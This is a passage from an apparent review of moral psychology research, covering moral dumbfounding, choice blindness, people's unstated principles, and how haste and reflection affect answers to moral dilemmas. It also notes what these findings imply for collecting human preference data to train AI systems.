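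McHugh and colleagues proposed that a judgement should count as based on a reason only if the person mentions the reason unprompted, endorses it when asked, and applies it consistently in other situations. Few participants met all three conditions for reasons about harm, and some admitted they had no reason for their judgement.

This standard may be too strict. People fail to mention considerations they care about, as Freedman and colleagues cautioned about their own participants. A reason can also influence people who apply it inconsistently. For example, someone can condemn incest partly because it may harm people and still accept boxing, which also harms people, because she also values the boxers' freedom to take risks.

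The rate of dumbfounding depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues found rates of 20% and 16% in two computer tasks when they counted only people who admitted having no reason. The rates rose to 32% and 24% when they also counted people who typed declarations such as "it's just wrong". Researchers dispute whether to count these declarations, which Royzman and colleagues regard as loosely worded appeals to a moral rule.

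McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, used the narrower measure outside Western countries. Participants read a story, answered three counterarguments, and then chose between saying that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a reason. These are the shares who chose the middle option:

| Story | Chinese students (42 people) | Indian participants (181 people) |
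|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save a wife (Heinz) | 19% | 11% |
| Pushing someone off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% |
| Incest | 17% | 18% |
| Eating part of a dead body | 31% | 24% |

About half of the people in each group chose this option for at least one story. The bridge story produced at least as much dumbfounding as the incest story, so dumbfounding was not confined to taboos. If these answers are genuine, researchers who use sacrificial dilemmas should expect some participants to have no explanation for their judgments.

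However, some of the answers may not be genuine. In the Chinese group, 28 of the 42 students chose one of the two options that called Heinz's theft wrong, but only 10 rated it as wrong right afterwards, so at least 18 chose an option that did not match their own rating. McHugh and colleagues showed that the rates were significantly greater than zero, but careless answers alone could produce that result, because about a third of people who click at random will choose the middle option.

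Researchers don't know why people become dumbfounded. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, tested two leading explanations in seven experiments and found only weak evidence for either. A later theoretical article, *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, proposes that people learn to treat taboo acts as wrong through repeated encounters in which nobody discusses the reasons. On this account, a child learns that incest is wrong mostly by seeing adults recoil and change the subject. That would explain why people are certain that incest is wrong but can't say much about why. It fits less well with the results from the Indian participants, who were dumbfounded more often by the bridge than by incest.

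### Reasons for answers that people did not give

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran a moral version of the experiment with switched photographs of faces. They gave a paper survey to 160 people walking through a park, who rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people judged general principles, and others judged issues in the Swedish news at the time. The researchers then secretly reversed people's answers.

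Participants filled in a survey on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. Participants then turned back to the first page, read aloud three of their answers, two of which had been reversed, and explained them to the experimenter.

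Participants immediately noticed about 41% of the reversals, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The figure rises to 47% when it includes reversals that participants said afterwards had seemed wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of participants defending the reversed answers. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

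People noticed reversals more often when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed 31% of reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing reversals. Politically active people noticed more reversals when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles.

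Participants' reasons for reversed answers can't have caused their original answers. This doesn't show that people also confabulate when nobody has changed their answers, but a listener could not easily tell confabulated reasons from real ones. Raters' estimates of a person's position tracked the ratings on the page at least as well for reversed answers as for unaltered ones. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reason came before the answer.

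Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy for people to correct an answer by setting no time limit and promising not to judge their opinions. But the experimenter restated each answer as the participant's own ("so you do agree that…"), and people may have trusted the form over their memory. Many of the issues also had good arguments on both sides. Someone with six considerations for a view and four against can make a decent case from the four without inventing anything. She would be confabulating only in presenting them as the reasons for her rating.

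Dumbfounded people keep a verdict after they run out of reasons for it, whereas Hall's participants readily found reasons for a verdict they had never given. Hall and colleagues thought their result was hard to reconcile with the view that moral judgements come from gut feelings, because on that view a reversed statement should have felt wrong. The findings may differ because most people have heard only one side of the question of incest but both sides of the debate about surveillance. If so, researchers can't infer how people hold one moral view from how they defend another.

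The experiment also shows that people can state a principle without being firmly committed to it. Some of the reversed statements were principles, such as the claim that an act that might harm the innocent is never permissible. When the researchers counted all corrections, people noticed these reversals no more often than reversals about current issues, so a survey that asked only for principles would not have avoided the problem.

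### Explaining ratings of AI replies

Annotators who compare AI replies sometimes have to justify their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether they would notice a swapped choice. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI replies and chose the better one from each. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why.

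Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. In one pair, both replies explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. One participant chose the reply about the planet Venus but, after the swap, praised the other as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Some justifications, like this one, drew on the reply swapped in. Others drew on the reply the person had chosen, and the rest were too vague to connect with either. Justifications written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write.

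Most people probably care less about which of two short replies is better than about government surveillance, and they had only just read these texts. They also had no letter or second reply on the page to remind them. People who missed a swap may have forgotten the text or thought the two replies equally good, so missing it doesn't show that their choice was arbitrary. The experiment does show that a plausible justification can't confirm that the system recorded the right choice, which gives developers reason for caution if they plan to learn annotators' values from their comments. It doesn't show that 91% of annotators' choices are wrong, because ordinary annotation systems record the choice at the click and don't swap anything.

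### Principles that people apply but cannot state

To find out whether people can state the principles they follow, researchers first need to know what those principles are. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser approached this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006) by writing pairs of stories that differed in one respect. Each pair tested one of three principles:

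- Action: harm that someone causes by acting is worse than the same harm that they allow by doing nothing.
- Intention: harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect (the doctrine of double effect).
- Contact: harm that involves touching the victim is worse than the same harm without touching.

Volunteers judged the stories online and then explained why they judged the two stories in a pair differently. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned a difference between the stories that could account for the different judgements. In pairs about action, about four in five explanations were sufficient, compared with about three in five for contact and only about one in three for intention.

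The same people, following the same procedure, could therefore explain some of their judgements but not others. This counts against both the claim that people have little access to their principles and the assumption that they can simply report them. But the explanations they did give may not have come from introspection. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, a reader who sees two stories side by side, one about pushing and one about standing by, can spot the difference without looking into her own mind.

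Some participants who identified physical contact as the difference denied that it mattered morally. A principle can therefore predict someone's answers even if she wouldn't endorse it. A reward model trained on her answers would learn to treat physical contact as morally important, a view she would reject as soon as someone pointed it out.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, gives the most developed account of how people could follow principles they can't state. He builds on Rawls's comparison of the sense of justice to a speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers reject "three red big buses", for example, though few can state the rule it breaks. Mikhail distinguishes operative principles, which produce a judgement, from express principles, which people cite to justify it. On his view, people's difficulty in stating principles that justify their judgements is no evidence that they lack operative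 ones.

In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail describes how a judgement about a trolley problem might work:

1. The reader works out which events in the story cause which others, and in what order.
2. She works out what the agent is trying to achieve, which acts are means to it and which effects are side effects.
3. She classifies the acts, for example as battery, meaning contact that the victim has not agreed to.
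4. She applies rules like those in law. One rule prohibits intentional battery and killing. Another permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the bad effect is neither the goal nor a means to it, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option exists.

The rules prohibit pushing the man off the footbridge because it uses battery as a means of stopping the trolley. They permit pulling the lever because it kills the man on the side track only as a side effect. Readers are aware of the verdict they reach but not of the steps that lead to it.

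Hauser, Mikhail and others (2007) used a pair of stories to test whether the distinction between means and side effects matters when nobody pushes anyone. In both, a man can turn a trolley onto a loop of track that would lead it back to the five people. In one version, the trolley stops because it hits a heavy man on the loop. In the other, it stops because it hits a heavy object, and a man standing in front of the object also dies. About 56% of those who judged the first version said that turning the trolley was permissible, compared with 72% for the second. The difference is in the direction that Mikhail's rules predict, but it is only 16 percentage points, and more than half of people accepted the turn in the first version, which the rules prohibit.

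The comparison with grammar also has limits. A speaker does not start accepting "three red big buses" because of the sentence she read before it, but even philosophers rated the lever case differently depending on which story they read first. And if nearly all native speakers reject a phrase, it is ungrammatical in their dialect, and nothing further could show them wrong. But people think a moral intuition can be mistaken, as the volunteers who disowned the contact principle did. An unstated rule therefore explains a person's answers without showing that they express her considered judgement.

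### Judging without general principles

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that good moral judgements come from principles, whether or not people can state them. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defends moral particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of suitable general principles. If he is right, someone can judge well without having any principle to report, so a questioner who calls her unprincipled has not identified a fault in her judgement.

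Dancy's main argument is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the borrower finds out that the lender stole it from a library. Likewise, the pleasure an act brings is usually a point in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. A list of features with fixed weights would get such cases wrong. Dancy compares this with ordinary evidence. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red.

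Defenders of principles reply that these examples only show the principles were too crude. "Return borrowed things to their rightful owner" deals with the stolen book, and "promote pleasure that is not pleasure in another's suffering" deals with the torturer. Dancy can answer that new exceptions will keep turning up. Examples can't easily settle whether the list of exceptions ever ends, since each side can always add another example.

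Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raise a different objection to particularism. People learn to use words like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, often in agreement with one another. They could hardly do so if wrong acts had nothing in common. Particularists can reply that people learn by noticing resemblances to earlier cases, much as they learn to recognise faces, without there being a rule short enough to state. Particularists who reply this way still accept that there is a pattern, which is all a researcher needs to predict people's answers.

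Dancy's particularism implies that how much a feature counts can depend on what else is true of the patient. Having elderly dependents, for example, might count strongly for a patient who looks after them and not at all for one who has abandoned them. Boerstler and colleagues added up a separate weight for each feature, so a year of life gained counted the same for every patient. Researchers could test particularism in the kidney studies by adding weights for combinations of features and checking whether predictions of new choices improve. This would take more questions, because five features already make ten pairs, and each pair needs its own weight.

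Someone's answers may not be arbitrary even if a formula predicts them badly, because she may be judging each case on its particulars. If so, she should usually make the same choice when she sees the same case again, as Boerstler's participants generally did even on controversial comparisons. She should also be able to say what makes a case different from a similar one.

### Asking for reasons as well as verdicts

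Researchers who ask for reasons should test them, and should not discard an answer because it comes without one. Suppose a participant chooses to give a kidney to the younger of two patients and writes that the younger patient would gain more years of life. The researcher can then offer a pair in which the older patient would gain more years. If the participant cares about years of life, she should now choose the older patient, but if she favours youth for its own sake, she should choose the younger one again. If both kinds of participant follow their real reason 86% of the time, someone who cares about years of life is about six times as likely (0.86/0.14) to choose the older patient as someone who favours youth. Even one follow-up choice is therefore substantial evidence about the participant's real reason.

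The researcher should also find out what the participant believes about the facts. The students in Royzman's study rejected the claim that nobody would be harmed, and an interviewer who never asked about it would have mistaken a disagreement about consequences for a judgement without reasons. In the kidney survey, the researcher would similarly ask how long the participant expects each patient to live after the transplant before inferring her view of age from her choice.

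Interviewers should ask an open question before offering a list of reasons, because once participants have seen the list, it is impossible to know which reasons they would have thought of themselves. The interviewer should also make clear that "I just think it's wrong" is an acceptable answer, and that a moral rule counts as a reason even if nobody is harmed. Otherwise people may invent a reason to satisfy the interviewer, or withdraw one they still believe.

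A researcher who infers a principle from a participant's choices should show it to her in plain words, along with a case where it gives an unwelcome result. Her agreement alone would be weak evidence that she holds the principle, since people also agreed with reversed versions of their own answers. The researcher can avoid that problem by having her judge the case again without seeing her earlier answer. Explaining a judgement may still change it, and researchers can detect this only by comparing her with people who gave verdicts without reasons.

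## Hurried answers, and whether time and reflection improve them

People seldom take long to answer moral questions in a survey. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, even the controversial choices took only around ten seconds. Critics conclude that such answers reflect a first reaction and not what people would think with more time. This is a serious problem only if slower answers differ often enough to matter and are better evidence of what people value. Researchers have mostly tested how often they differ.

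### Answers that are just good enough

People may hurry even when nobody is rushing them. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that answering a survey question well takes real effort, and that many respondents stop once they have an answer that is good enough. He called this satisficing, a word he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, respondents go through all four steps Tourangeau described, but carelessly. They read the question loosely, recall one or two considerations and take the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgement and choose an answer that looks reasonable.

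Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the question is hard, when respondents find that kind of thinking difficult, and when they have little motivation to do it well. Motivation tends to fade as a questionnaire goes on. At least two of these conditions could have led to satisficing in the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, because weighing age against drinking is hard and participants earned one dollar no matter how carefully they chose.

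Respondents who satisfice may choose the first acceptable option on a list, agree with statements regardless of their content, favour keeping things as they are, give a whole block of items the same rating, answer "don't know" or pick at random. None of these patterns proves that a particular answer came from satisficing, because some people sincerely give the same answer. Someone who gives ten moral rules the same high rating may think that all ten are very important.

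Researchers can learn more from a series of answers if they randomise the layout. Suppose a survey shows the 28 pairs of kidney patients side by side, with the left and right positions assigned at random. A participant who chose only by the patients' traits would pick the left-hand patient in 24 or more pairs about once in 11,000 surveys, so anyone who does this is almost certainly responding to position.

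This check doesn't catch someone who saves effort by always choosing the younger patient. Her answers will look like those of a person who believes the young should come first. However, the two patients are the same age in 12 of the 28 pairs, so she can't use that rule there. If she consistently chooses the healthier patient in those pairs, she is at least reading the rest of the description.

### Haste in sacrificial dilemmas

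Most experiments on haste and moral judgement test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene argues that fast emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgements, in which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Slow, controlled reasoning tends to produce utilitarian judgements, in which the right act is whatever saves the most lives. If he is right, hurried people should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and a survey that people rush through will underestimate how many would approve of the sacrifice on reflection.

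Greene's first behavioural evidence, from 2001, was that people took a long time to approve of acts like pushing a man off a footbridge. McGuire and colleagues later found that this pattern came from a few dilemmas in which almost everybody had rejected the proposed act. When they removed those dilemmas, the pattern disappeared.

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tried to interfere with controlled reasoning. Participants judged hard dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. In one dilemma, unless a parent smothers a crying baby, enemy soldiers will find and kill a whole group of people, including the baby. The extra task made people slower to approve of such acts but did not affect how fast they refused. The theory predicts that the task should also make approval less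 common, but it did not. For interpreting survey answers, this matters more than the difference in speed, because a survey records only the answer.

The slower approvals may also have a simpler explanation. As Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* pointed out, people who approve of a sacrifice often do so because of the number of lives at stake, and watching a stream of digits might interfere with thinking about numbers in particular. Researchers could test this by having people watch for letters or colours instead.

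Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked participants to memorise a pattern of dots before a moral dilemma and reproduce it afterwards. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that a harder pattern made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but not less willing to kill one to save 500. Critics of Greene's theory drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Because the number of lives at stake changed people's answers only when the pattern was hard, they argued that being busy had made people more willing to act when many lives were at stake. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reviews other experiments in which memorising dots or digits reduced utilitarian choices, and describes the question as unsettled.

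In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) limited people's time instead. Sixty-seven psychology students at the University of Basel read ten dilemmas and said whether the proposed act was morally right. About half had at most eight seconds to answer once the question appeared, and took less than three on average. The rest had to wait three minutes before answering. In three of the dilemmas, the act involved using force against an innocent person as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The hurried students said no in 52% of these cases and the others in 31%. In a second experiment, 80 students were told only to answer quickly and intuitively or to take as long as they liked. The gap was nearly as large (50% against 32%). In the other seven dilemmas, where the harm was a side effect or less direct, haste made no significant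 difference.

Guessing might explain part of this, since people who click at random refuse half the time, about as often as the hurried students did. But it can't explain everything, because students with the eight-second limit refused only 21% of the time in two dilemmas where forceful acts caused harm as a side effect, and random clicking would have brought that figure closer to 50% too.

A general reluctance to act is harder to rule out. Refusing meant leaving things as they were, and people who are saving effort tend to favour that. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated this tendency from people's moral views by writing several versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting did more good than harm and whether moral norms forbade or required it. People who are sensitive to consequences or norms will change their answers from version to version, while people who are reluctant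 to act will keep refusing. Gawronski and colleagues found that mental load mainly increased the reluctance to act. If time pressure works the same way, a hurried refusal is weak evidence that the person thinks the act is wrong.

Waiting may also affect people's answers as much as deliberate reflection does. Suter and Hertwig gave another 34 students a distracting task for three minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. These students refused in 31% of the cases involving force, the same rate as students who had three minutes to think. Suter and Hertwig suggested that people might go on working on a problem unconsciously. A first emotional reaction might also weaken within three minutes whatever people are doing. Even the hurried students had spent almost half a minute reading each story before the clock started, so some of them had probably made up their minds by then.

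Gustav Tinghög and colleagues ran much larger tests in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016). Here are the average rates at which people approved of the sacrifice or other proposed act across all the dilemmas in each study. Suter and Hertwig's averages combine their results for different types of dilemma.

| Experiment | People | Approved when hurried | Approved with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
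| Suter and Hertwig: eight-second limit or three-minute wait | 67 | 59% | 68% |
| Suter and Hertwig: instructions to be quick or to take their time | 80 | 60% | 66% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: time pressure or delay | 1,102 | 49% | 45% |

In the large study, people under time pressure approved slightly more often, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tinghög and colleagues also compared 143 people under mental load with 168 who had no extra task. Those under load approved slightly less often, but also not significantly. Averaging over all the dilemmas dilutes an effect that occurs only in the hardest ones, but Suter and Hertwig's averages are just as diluted and still differ by 6 to 9 points in the direction Greene's theory predicts.

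The wider literature looks more like the large study than the small ones. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) combined published experiments that had limited people's time, kept their minds busy, tired them out beforehand or encouraged them to rely on intuition or reasoning. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant. The same was true when Rehren looked only at dilemmas involving direct personal harm. In the experiment in *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024), time pressure by itself did not change people's choices.

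### A fast answer and a slow one from the same person

As with framing effects, the average can stay similar while people's answers change in opposite directions, so researchers need both a fast and a slow answer from each person.

In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked participants to answer each dilemma twice, first with the response that came to mind and then after thinking more carefully. According to Quinlan and Cohen's summary of the results, participants approved of the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases and refused both times in about 10%. They switched from refusal to approval in about 11%, which leaves about 5% in which they switched from approval to refusal.

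The slow answer differed from the fast one about 16% of the time, and approval rose from roughly 79% to 85%. Most of the changes went in the direction Greene's theory predicts. About half of the initial refusals became approvals, while only about one in sixteen initial approvals became refusals. But 87% of the people who approved after thinking had also approved at first, so most of them had not needed slow reasoning to overcome a first impulse to refuse.

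The 16% figure could overstate or understate the effect of thinking. Some answers would have changed anyway, as 14% did within a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. But people who have just given an answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect. Adding a group that gave a quick answer twice would show how much answers vary by chance, and adding one that gave only a slow answer would show how much giving a first answer makes people stick to it.

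If the figure is roughly right, a quick answer to a dilemma matches the slower one about five times in six. A researcher who used quick answers to estimate how many people approve of a sacrifice would be off by about 6 percentage points. Rewording a moral question typically changes the result by more, between 9 and 20 points. Quick answers are a less reliable guide to what one person thinks, especially if that person's quick answer was to refuse the sacrifice.

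None of this shows how people reached their answers. Psychologists usually classify an approval as utilitarian and a refusal as deontological. Quinlan and Cohen object that this assumes people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice and that nobody makes mistakes. A participant might pull the lever because she thinks a brave person would, or because she misread which track had five people on it. Quinlan and Cohen also describe a check in which five professional philosophers reviewed a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's. The philosophers found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 48% of those involving personal harm and 45% of the others. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether answers changed than of which values people gave more weight to.

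### Prompts to reflect

People given extra time may not use it to think, so some researchers have tried to prompt reflection directly. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test before a set of dilemmas. The test consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20 together. The correct answer is 5 cents. The researchers expected catching such a mistake to put people in a more reflective mood. People who took the test first approved of more sacrifices, especially if they had done well on it.

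Two attempts to replicate this result, from 2018 and 2023, both failed, according to FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public record of replications. People's scores on the test have also been only weakly linked to their judgements in larger samples. Aktas, Yilmaz and Bahçekapili found a correlation of 0.15 among 269 people but none among another 246, and the 2018 replication found a correlation of 0.08 among 316.

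Paxton and colleagues also had participants read the story of Julie and Mark, siblings who decide to have sex, with either a strong or a weak argument in their defence. The strong argument was that people evolved a disgust for incest because inbreeding causes birth defects, a reason that didn't apply here because the siblings used contraception. The weak one was roughly that more sex between siblings would mean more love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had extra time before answering.

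If this finding is sound, we learn more from it than from the experiments on haste. The extra time seems to have helped people tell a good argument from a bad one, since both arguments would have become more persuasive if it had only made people more compliant. The finding also counts against the claim that prompting never helps. Many of the people whom Haidt and his colleagues interviewed about the same story did keep their verdicts through a series of counterarguments, but they had an interviewer waiting for a reply and may have had little time to consider whether he or she was right. In the study that gave people extra time, though, the researchers had to decide which argument was strong, and on more contested questions people will disagree about that too.

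*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but didn't make them more sensitive to consequences or change how willing they were to act. Under Greene's theory, reflection should have made them more sensitive to consequences. A researcher who adds "explain your answer" to a survey therefore can't assume that answers will move in the same direction as they would after a long pause or a good argument.

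Another kind of prompt asks people to imagine being someone else. Rawls's veil of ignorance is a device for finding fair principles for a society by having people choose them without knowing what place they will have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, adapted it to specific dilemmas in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. For the footbridge dilemma, for example, participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in danger, which gave them a five-in-six chance of dying if nobody pushed the man and a one-in-six chance if somebody did. After answering this version, they judged the ordinary one.

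People who had reasoned in this way later made more utilitarian choices in a classic dilemma, a medical dilemma, and a question about whom self-driving cars should protect. They were also more likely to choose the more effective of two charities for a real donation. Huang and colleagues found that practice with probabilities, simply taking another person's perspective, and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a first number or answer) could not explain the change.

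Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that these findings support consequentialist ethics, on which an act's results determine whether it is right. This is too strong, because the exercise favours that answer. A participant who wants to survive, and has an equal chance of being anyone, has to prefer whichever act kills fewer people. The question excludes the objection that the man on the footbridge never agreed to die, which is the main reason people give for not pushing him. Rawls refused to give people behind the veil such odds, and thought they would choose principles that protect whoever is worst off. A participant who approves of the push after the exercise may have found the argument convincing, or may only have wanted to match the answer she had just given.

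The case that the veil improves judgement is stronger when the participants have something to gain. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they tended to support it if they first considered which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. The researchers ran the study with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276.

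Participants' own ages shouldn't determine their views on who gets a ventilator, and Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement exclude anyone who stands to gain. By that standard, the older participants' later answers were better than their first ones. This doesn't show that younger patients should come first, because younger participants also had an interest in the outcome, and the exercise moved the older participants towards the policy that benefits the young.

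### Changed, more stable or better

Reflection can change an answer, make it more stable (the person gives the same answer next time), or make it better (closer to her considered judgement). The experiments on haste and those with reflection tests measured only change, as did most of the work on the veil. To test stability, researchers would have to ask the same people again days later, and to test improvement they would need something to compare the answers with.

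Timothy Wilson, who had run the stockings experiment, found such a standard for jam in the ratings of experts. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed with the experts much less (average correlation 0.11) than those who just tasted and rated them (0.55). In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others considered every feature of every course. Both exercises made their choices agree less with expert opinion.

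A change of mind could be for better or worse, so judging it requires a standard. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that the attitudes people form while thinking about reasons may be better informed and less impulsive than their old ones. They therefore used people's later satisfaction with their choices as the standard. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks afterwards than students who had chosen without doing so.

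Wilson's explanation was that people notice only some of what makes them like something. When they have to give reasons, they think of whatever is easy to put into words and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. For example, it is easier to write that a jam has lumps than to say what is pleasant about its flavour.

Zaller and Feldman's model shows how this could make answers both more stable and worse. The person in the earlier example has six considerations for giving younger patients priority and four against. Suppose each of the four against is twice as likely to come to mind when she has to write down reasons, because "that's age discrimination" is easier to put into words than a vague feeling that old people have had their turn. Each consideration that comes to mind then has a 57% chance of being against (8 in 14). If she goes by the majority of three, she answers "against" 61%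 of the time. If she thinks harder and goes by the majority of nine, she answers "against" 67% of the time, and the chance that two of her answers will differ drops from 48% to 44%. Her answers are then more consistent, but they go against the balance of her considerations more often.

The jam results may not carry over to moral questions. A reason for liking a jam is no worse for being hard to put into words, but people who are denied a kidney or a ventilator are entitled to know why. Perhaps, then, moral reasons that a person can state should count for more than ones she can't. If so, focusing on reasons they could state might improve the students' judgments about policy, even though it made their judgments about jam worse.

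Trained tasters can provide an outside standard for jam because everyone roughly agrees what jam is for, and the tasters can judge how well it serves that purpose. That standard is imperfect, since a student may truly enjoy a jam that experts dislike. Moral questions have no equivalent panel of experts. Moral philosophers disagree with one another about sacrificial dilemmas, and the order in which they read the dilemmas affected their answers, as it does for other people, even after they were told to reflect.

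De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against treating deliberate thinking as correct by definition. This assumption comes naturally to psychologists who have studied puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, because the slower answer is usually right and anyone can check it. Nobody can check whether it is right to push the man off the footbridge. We can't call the slower answer better because it is more utilitarian without assuming that utilitarians are right. Nor can we call it better because it is slower, since the experiment was supposed to find out whether slower answers are better.

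Researchers can check parts of a moral answer. If a participant's reason depends on a belief about survival after a transplant, researchers can compare that belief with medical records. They can test whether a strong argument persuades people more than a weak one, and whether people's answers depend on their own age or income. They can also show people their quick and slow answers together, without saying which is which, and ask which one they stand by. If people mostly chose the slow answer, that would be some evidence that reflection had improved their answers by their own standards. But people might just prefer whichever answer they gave last, so researchers would have to wait until participants had forgotten the order before asking.

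### Predicting slow judgements

Even if slow judgements are better, they are expensive to collect. In 2018, a group led by Owain Evans, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Andreas Stuhlmüller, of the research organisation Ought, proposed a way to need fewer of them. Their paper, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, suggests collecting many quick judgements and a smaller number of slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. The project's page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a blog headline claiming that San Juan's city council had voted to impeach its mayor. A reader can guess within seconds whether this is true, but would have to look it up to be confident.

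Evans and colleagues wanted an alternative to training systems on clicks and likes, which take only a second. A recommender system that could predict what people would say after careful study might suggest a book they would still value after finishing it, instead of one with an attractive cover. Ought also hoped to train AI systems more generally by helping people make better judgements, then training fast models to predict those judgements.

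The group built a web app to collect the data. Participants estimated quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and judged whether statements by politicians were true. Both kinds of question have a correct answer, so the researchers could check whether answers improved with time. According to FHI, people gave better answers when they had more time for thinking and research. The researchers then compared several standard prediction methods on the data. The project did not become the line of research they had hoped for, and Ought discontinued the app. In slides looking back on the work, Evans and colleagues joke about spending a million dollars and getting no conference paper.

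The same approach would be harder to apply to moral questions. On the dilemmas that Bago and De Neys used, simply predicting that the slow answer will match the quick one would be right in about 84% of cases. A trained model would be useful only if it could identify many of the other 16%, some of which are probably random changes that no model could predict. Developers would also have to decide what kind of slow judgement to predict. A model trained on answers given after a veil-of-ignorance exercise would predict more utilitarian views than one trained on answers from people who had listed their reasons.

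*Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) compared people's fast and slow answers to 45 questions with the answers of language models. For each question, 30 people gave a quick answer and then a slower one. The largest change in the share of answers going to any of the six options was a drop of 11 percentage points. Most of the questions tested reasoning, such as whether a conclusion follows from two statements, but ten were about guilt. The design would suit moral dilemmas too, provided that the slow phase gave people the relevant facts and much more time than most of these experiments have allowed.

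## What a written question and a typed answer leave out

Most of the experiments so far compared one written question with another. Participants read about people who did not exist, and their answers had no consequences for themselves or anyone else. Someone reading a question doesn't see or hear the people concerned and learns little of their background. The researcher gets a mark or a few typed words, without the tone, the hesitation or most of what the person would have said aloud. To find out how much this missing information matters, researchers have to compare writing with something else.

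### Paying to spare a stranger pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them they could spend it to protect a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it and paying nothing left it at full strength. Participants could keep whatever they had left, multiplied by a random number up to ten. They met the stranger, tried a mild shock themselves and watched the stranger's hand react on video. The stranger worked for the researchers, and the video was a recording.

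Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while people in the real task kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any money, but everyone in the real task kept some. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74% wrongly predicted that participants would keep less money if the shocks were real.

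The average and spread of the readers' answers are exactly what would result if two readers kept the whole £20 and the other 24 kept nothing, so the average of £1.53 does not show that many of them were slightly selfish. The written question asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, but people in the real task made 20 separate choices and could pay 40p to make a shock milder. A reader who would have paid to make some shocks milder had no obvious way to say so, so part of the gap may come from the form of the question.

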